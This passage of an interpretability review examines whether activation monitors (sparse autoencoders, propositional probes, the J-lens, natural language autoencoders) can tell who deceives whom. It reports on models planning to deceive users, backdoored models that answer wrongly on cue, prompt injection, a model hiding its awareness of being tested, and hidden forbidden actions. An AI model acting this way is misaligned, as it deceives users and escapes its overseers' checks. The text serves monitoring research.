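To test whether the network used the address, the researchers copied the address that matched the question onto a different fact. The network then gave the two facts' answers about equal scores. When the researchers also corrupted the original address, the network switched to the wrong fact's answer. The right answer's logit went from 24 above the wrong answer's to 24 below it. The address therefore passes the tests of decoding and causal use.

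The sparse autoencoders had 1,024 latents, with about eight active at a time, and reconstructed the activations well enough to preserve the network's perfect accuracy. The researchers then found the latent that best identified each entity, relation, address and answer, and scored it by F1, which is 1 if a latent activates on every correct example and no others. In the vector that combined the outputs of both heads, the best latents averaged 0.96 for answers but only 0.20 for full addresses.

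The low score for addresses overstates the autoencoder's failure. Since an address is a sum, the most natural sparse description would use one latent for "Alice" and one for "lives-in", and neither could identify the full address alone. There were also almost as many addresses as latents, and the latents had to describe the answers too. A fairer test is whether the autoencoder found entities and relations separately. On the output of the address head alone, it found them only partly, with average scores of 0.59 for entities and 0.78 for relations.

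The latents must jointly contain the address, since the rebuilt activations worked, but reading them one at a time would give an unclear picture of it. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because the network was tiny, its facts were artificial, and each comma stored only one fact, so the network never had to keep several pairs apart in one vector. The write-up calls this "not a full dark-matter result".

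### Letting features interact

Some researchers have changed the autoencoder so that it can represent combinations explicitly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the usual encoder but added products of latents to the decoder:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i z_i a_i+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}z_i z_j\,b_{ij}+\lambda_3\sum_{i,j,k}z_i z_j z_k\,c_{ijk}.$$

The first sum is the ordinary dictionary, and the others add a direction for each pair or triple of active latents. For example, when "star" and "coffee" are both active, their product can add a direction for Starbucks, so the company doesn't need its own latent. To limit the number of parameters, the pairs and triples share a small set of components.

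Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary autoencoders on four language models. They used one latent to classify texts by properties such as topic or language, and PolySAE's F1 score averaged about 8 percentage points higher. The gain was 12 points on GPT-2 Small but only 3 on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model. The strength of a learned interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often its two latents appeared together, so the interactions didn't just reflect common pairs. GPT-4o-mini rated 12% of 70,000 interactions as highly interpretable, although a language model's rating is only a stand-in for human understanding.

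The steering experiments provide less evidence about interactions. PolySAE did better than an ordinary autoencoder at steering towards 21 of 27 combined concepts, such as the Keystone pipeline from "Canada" and "oil". But the researchers steered by adding the two latents' ordinary directions, without the direction for their product. The result suggests that training with products improves the ordinary dictionary, but the experiments didn't test whether the product directions themselves can steer a model.

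PolySAE can represent what a combination of latents means by multiplying them, but it also doesn't solve the binding problem, because multiplication can't restore a pairing that the latents have already lost. The product of "duck" and "capybara" is the same in either order, so it can't show which animal is on top. If a red apple and a green pear activate the latents for both colors and both fruits equally, every product is active, including red with pear. A green apple and a red pear would give the same products.

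In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that the same activations store both the identity of features and how those features combine. "Surprise" might contribute to joy when it occurs with "birthday", and to anxiety when it occurs with "diagnosis". Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on a 3-billion-parameter language model, together with extra components that combine the latents. This reduced the reconstruction error by 41%. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction also distorted the model's predictions about 52% less.

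Most of this improvement came from an additional linear component, which can't represent interactions. It reduced the distortion by 51% on its own, while the component that multiplies latents reduced it by 9%. The extra components made up about a third of the system's parameters, so some of the gain may come from greater capacity. In an earlier version of the system, changing one integration feature affected formal and emotional words in a way that depended on both properties. But judging by the texts that most activated them, such features mainly responded to words like "that" or to closing brackets, and Claflin acknowledges that the features remain largely opaque. So an autoencoder can describe a network's activations more accurately without being easier to interpret.

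### What a list of features is good for

A sparse autoencoder can be useful even if it never shows a binding. Mueller and colleagues found that supervised probes identify known concepts considerably better, and recommend probes when researchers know what they are looking for. *Position* (2025) defends sparse autoencoders as a way to discover concepts when researchers don't know what to look for. For example, finding a latent for an applicant's religion in a model that screens job applications is valuable even if the latent doesn't show which applicant it describes. Researchers can then use a more specific method to investigate the pairing.

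Researchers can also study groups of latents instead of single ones. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that latents that activate together form modules with causal effects on the model. If researchers could estimate the matrix that connects echo features, they might also be able to pair "duck on top" with "duck underneath" automatically, turning an apparently redundant dictionary into a table of concepts and roles.

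In some settings, a single latent may be enough to represent a relation. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on small transformers that solve mazes, and looked for latents that represent connections between two cells. Comparing mazes with and without a connection didn't isolate the right latents at first, so the researchers used decision trees to find them. A dictionary can have a separate latent for each connection because a small grid has a limited number of them and each appears in many mazes, but it can't have one for every new pairing of a person and a food that a text might contain.

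## Monitors that read who does what to whom

The same few words can describe a model that plans to deceive its user or, with the roles swapped, a user who plans to deceive the model. Someone overseeing an AI system would want an alarm in the first case, but the second may be an ordinary conversation in which a user tries to trick a chatbot. A monitor that lists the concepts in the model's activations would list "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" for both, just as the simple feature code gave the same four numbers for both pairs of fruit.

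The example comes from *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a recent tool for reading activations keeps track of roles. An earlier tool, the propositional probe, was designed specifically to decode pairings.

### Joining names to attributes

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) wanted to turn a model's activations into a list of simple statements, such as "Greg works as a nurse". Each of their texts described two people by country, favourite food and occupation. The 60 names and 71 attributes allow 4,260 possible statements, so they built the statements from parts instead of training a probe for each one.

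The first part recognises words. Every name and attribute gets a direction, which is the average activation for that word minus the average for its category. The probe for a category outputs the word whose direction best matches a token, or nothing if no match is strong enough. This takes only 131 directions.

The second part joins the words. For each attribute, it measures how strongly the attribute's token is bound to each name and picks the best match. This relies on the tags called binding IDs. Swapping two tags requires only the difference between them, but a monitor has to measure whether any two tokens have matching tags, so Feng and colleagues looked for the directions that the tags occupy:

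1. They take a text such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." They move the tags of the two names to their midpoint, and do the same for the countries. The model can then only guess who lives where.
2. They push Alice's vector by *x* and Bob's by −*x*, and push Laos by *y* and Peru by −*y*.
3. They ask where each person lives and measure *F*(*x*,*y*), the average probability of the correct country.

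If *x* and *y* match, the pushes restore the pairing and *F* rises above 0.5. For small pushes,

$$F(x,y)\approx 0.5+x^{\top}Hy,$$

where *H* is a matrix of second derivatives, called a Hessian. Suppose there are two dimensions and *H* has 0.3 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. With *x* = (1,0) and *y* = (1,0), *F* is 0.8, so the model usually places Alice in Laos. With *y* = (0,1), *F* stays at 0.5, because the second dimension plays no part in binding. With *y* = (−1,0), *F* is 0.2, and the model mostly places her in Peru.

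Feng and colleagues kept the 50 strongest of 5,120 directions in Tulu-2-13B, a model based on Llama 2, and called them the binding subspace. When they swapped only this part of the activations between two names, the model swapped the names' countries. This also worked in texts with three people, although they had found the subspace using texts with two. A subspace they trained directly on such swaps failed to swap the second and third people. The successful swaps are good causal evidence that the Hessian method finds directions the model uses for binding.

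### Stories, translations and unfaithful answers

The researchers trained the word probes on template sentences, then tested the whole method on stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kinds of facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. The table compares the decoded statements with the answers the model gave when asked directly. Overlap is the number of statements found in both the decoded list and the true list, divided by the number found in either. For example, if six statements are true and the decoded list contains five of them plus one wrong statement, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

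| Text | Overlap, probes | Overlap, answers | All correct, probes | All correct, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% | 100% |
| Stories | 0.90 | 0.98 | 55% | 93% |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 | 26% | 40% |

Most of the errors in Spanish probably came from failing to recognise words. The food probe found the right foods in only 58% of the texts. If the four word probes made independent errors, all four would be right in about 35% of the texts, not far above the 26% for the whole method. The binding subspace was still essential, since replacing it with a random one reduced the overlap on template sentences from 0.99 to 0.33.

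On ordinary texts, asking the model works at least as well as using the probes. The probes become more useful when the model's answers are unreliable. Feng and colleagues tested three such settings, including one where an instruction in the input pushed the model towards wrong answers and another where training had made the model answer wrongly under certain conditions. In both of these, the statements the probes decoded stayed much closer to the text than the model's answers did.

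The third setting involved gender stereotypes about occupations. The probes and the model's answers both did worse when a text contradicted a stereotype, but the probes were significantly less biased. This suggests that stereotypes affect both how the model pairs people with attributes and how it answers. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) repeated this kind of comparison with its own method of reading bindings, which did notably better than the Hessian method on texts that contradicted the stereotype.

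These results come close to the test of fault-finding, because a disagreement between the decoded statements and an answer could mean that the answer is wrong. But the probe could also be wrong. On the English stories, the model's answers were all correct for 93% of the texts, while the decoded statements were all correct for 55%. A monitor that flagged every disagreement would therefore raise false alarms on at least 38% of the stories.

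The method also becomes less reliable in more complex texts. With three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. Long descriptions between a name and its country did no harm, but the probes did poorly when the names and countries appeared in a nested order. Changes over time could be another problem. Tang and colleagues found no consistent record of all the boxes' contents at the final token in Llama-3.1-70B, much as in the smaller CodeLlama. Because objects can keep their original tags after a swap, a propositional probe might output an outdated arrangement.

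The method has a more basic limit in the deception example, because it infers the relation from the kind of attribute. A country, for instance, always means "lives in". When a sentence relates two parties of the same kind, knowing that they belong together doesn't show which one is the deceiver. Feng and colleagues suggest extending their approach to roles and changing situations.

### How the J-lens lists words

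*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. It doesn't need a set of names and countries chosen in advance.

To build the lens for one layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to a token's vector *h* would affect the model's final vectors for that token and the ones after it. A matrix called the Jacobian describes these effects. They average it over many positions in a thousand prompts:

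$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Here *ℓ* is the layer, *t* is the position of the changed token, and *t′* is the position where they measure the effect. They multiply an activation by *J_ℓ*, then apply the model's final step for turning a vector into word scores. The highest-scoring words form the list.

The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular prompt. If a direction raises the score of "Peru" by 3 in one prompt and lowers it by 3 in another, its average effect is zero, so it contributes nothing to the lens's score for "Peru". A direction that raises the score by 1 in both prompts does contribute.

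This is a reason to expect the lens to miss binding IDs. The tag for the second pair might make "Peru" more likely in one text and "Japan" more likely in another, depending on which country is in that pair. Its effect on any one word could largely cancel out when averaged over many texts, even if the model needs the tag to answer correctly.

The lens captures a part of the activations that the researchers call the J-space. Each vector in it is a sum of a few of the lens's word directions, each multiplied by a positive number. According to Dawlah and colleagues, the J-space accounts for only 6 to 7% of the variation in the activations. Yet when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it, the model struggled with more complex reasoning, though it still wrote fluently.

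The lens can reveal things that the model's output doesn't mention. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it indicated that the model had noticed a bug in some code and had recognised suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In a model disposed to write malicious code, the words it listed included "secretly" and "trick". These are useful warnings, but they don't show who is tricking whom. The timing of a word doesn't settle this either, because a model trained as an assistant can have its own reactions in the J-space while it is still processing the user's message. If "trick" appears at that point, it could refer to the user or the model.

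The standard lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Dawlah and colleagues report that the lens's inventors acknowledged that the list lacks structure and left open whether the J-space binds concepts to roles.

Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda have since developed the R-lens, a version of the lens that calculates the effects differently to reduce errors in early layers. One passage in *A Bag of Concepts?* says the R-lens identifies relations, but the paper's introduction and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe only the different calculation. They also introduce their own version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor lists. It finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably, but it still produces a list of words.

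### Testing roles with doctors and lawyers

Dawlah and colleagues tested the open question on three models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last had been trained to follow instructions. The researchers wrote groups of four sentences that varied a person's role and place in the sentence separately, then asked the model who had performed the action. In one group, the question was who had treated someone. A positive score means that the model favoured "doctor" over "lawyer":

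| Sentence | Score for "doctor" |
|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

The sign depends on the role, regardless of who is mentioned first. The main experiments used 2,400 such sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger, in four grammatical constructions.

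The researchers took the vector for the sentence's last token about three quarters of the way through each model and split it into the J-space part, made from up to 16 word directions, and the remainder. They trained linear probes to decode the role from each part. Since 16 directions can hold less information than the whole vector, they also tested a random subspace of the same size. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

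| Decoded from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder without J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The model's activations therefore contain the roles, but almost all of this information lies outside the J-space. Linear probes can miss binding, as they did with DINOv2's summary token, so the researchers also tried quadratic probes. At the token for the person, the quadratic probes scored 52% on the J-space in Qwen and 45% in Gemma-3-12B, so the limits of linear probes don't seem to explain the result.

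The comparison with the random subspace is inexact because the method picks new word directions for every sentence, whereas the random directions stay the same throughout a run. This difference might make the J-space part harder for a probe to use. The claim that the J-space contains little role information is therefore safer than the claim that it contains less than a random subspace.

The high scores for the residual stream come from probes tested on the same pairs of people they were trained on. When the researchers trained probes on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy at the last token fell to about 28%. This is worse than guessing, which the researchers attribute to the setup of the test. At the person's own token, probes on the whole residual stream reached 59 to 64% on a new pair, and probes on the J-space reached 51 to 52%. So even probes on the whole residual stream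 didn't reliably identify "the one who acts" in new pairs, which a monitor would have to do if it were trained on other pairs and then applied to "model" and "user".

### Pushing and removing the lens's directions

Next, the researchers looked for a direction that represents a role and pushed the activations along it. This could make the model answer "doctor" more often without changing its representation of who treats whom. To tell these effects apart, they compared sentences in which the doctor acts with sentences in which the doctor is acted upon.

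In the example above, the average scores are 8.56 and −1.69, a gap of 10.25. A push that adds 1 to every score makes "doctor" more likely but doesn't change the gap. A push that changes the binding should narrow the gap, because it should affect the scores most when the doctor isn't already the one acting.

In Gemma-3-12B, pushing one way raised the score by 0.94 and pushing the other way lowered it by 0.99, while a random push had almost no effect. But the push didn't change the gap more than the controls did in any of the three models. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, even the strongest push had about the same effect on the gap as pushing along the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence.

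This is weak evidence that the J-space lacks binding, because the edits may not have worked properly. As a check, Dawlah and colleagues tried to replace one person with another, such as the doctor with the nurse, by swapping the directions for the two words. This should have been easier than changing a role, but it shifted the probability of the other word by less than half a percentage point in every model, when they had required 5 points. They acknowledge that their role edits may also have been too weak.

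Finally, they removed the ten most active word directions. Removing them could damage the model in general, so the researchers also asked which person matched a professional cue, a question that doesn't depend on who did what. They calculated what share of its margin for the right answer the model lost on each question, and subtracted the loss on the second from the loss on the first. The table calls the result the binding loss and shows the results at the token for the person:

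| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Binding loss | Binding loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% | 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3% | 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0% | 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |

The clearest evidence that binding depends on the J-space comes from Gemma-3-27B-IT. Its accuracy on the other question was still 92%, and the effect appeared with the J-lens, the R-lens and a second version of the J-lens. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence had no such effect in any model.

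Gemma-3-12B had a similar binding loss, but the researchers don't count it because the two questions weren't equally difficult for that model and its accuracy fell on both. They report damage specific to binding in one model out of three, but it would be more cautious to call Gemma-3-12B inconclusive at this token. The two Gemma models also differ in size and instruction training, so the experiment can't show which might explain a difference between them.

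Removing the J-space damages binding even though probes can barely decode roles from it. The J-space may contain information that the model needs to compute the roles, without containing the roles themselves. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the lens's top words included "Passive" and "noun", so the removal may have taken away grammatical information. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

Dawlah and colleagues conclude that a monitor based on these directions could miss a role that the model represents. The monitor could still raise an alarm whenever "deceive" appeared, and a person could then work out who was deceiving whom. But if users tried to deceive the model a hundred times as often as it tried to deceive them, about 99% of those alarms would concern the users' attempts. The tests used short English sentences about people, so it is an open question whether the same limit applies to a model's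 own plans.

### Translating activations into sentences

A sentence can express roles that a list of words leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that turns activations into text. The tool starts as two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

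This should somewhat encourage the first copy to describe roles correctly. If "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" produce different activations, swapping the roles in the description should make the reconstruction worse. But if roles account for only a small part of the activation, the reconstruction would be only slightly worse. Training also doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations.

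A sentence about deceiving normally needs a subject and an object, so a tool that writes sentences must assign these roles even if it has recovered only the concepts. It might guess and write "the model plans to deceive the user." A reader could easily mistake that guess for a decoded binding, whereas a bare list of words makes it obvious that the roles are missing.

The evidence so far concerns other uses. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped identify cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than those without it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that the descriptions can contain false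 claims and depend on which layer the tool reads, so even repeated themes need independent checks.

None of these results shows whether the descriptions preserve roles. Dawlah and colleagues suggest comparing the tool with the J-lens on Gemma-3-27B-IT. A simple test would use their sentences and count how often the description of one such as "the doctor treated the nurse" names the right person as the one who acted. Researchers could also swap the two people in the description and check whether the activation is rebuilt less accurately. If it isn't, training would have done little to reward getting the roles right.

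Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who check only a model's outputs and written reasoning may therefore miss more, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Lindsey's team at Anthropic also investigates incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators may need to know whether the model set out to deceive someone or was itself deceived by something in its input, and they can't determine this from a list of concepts.
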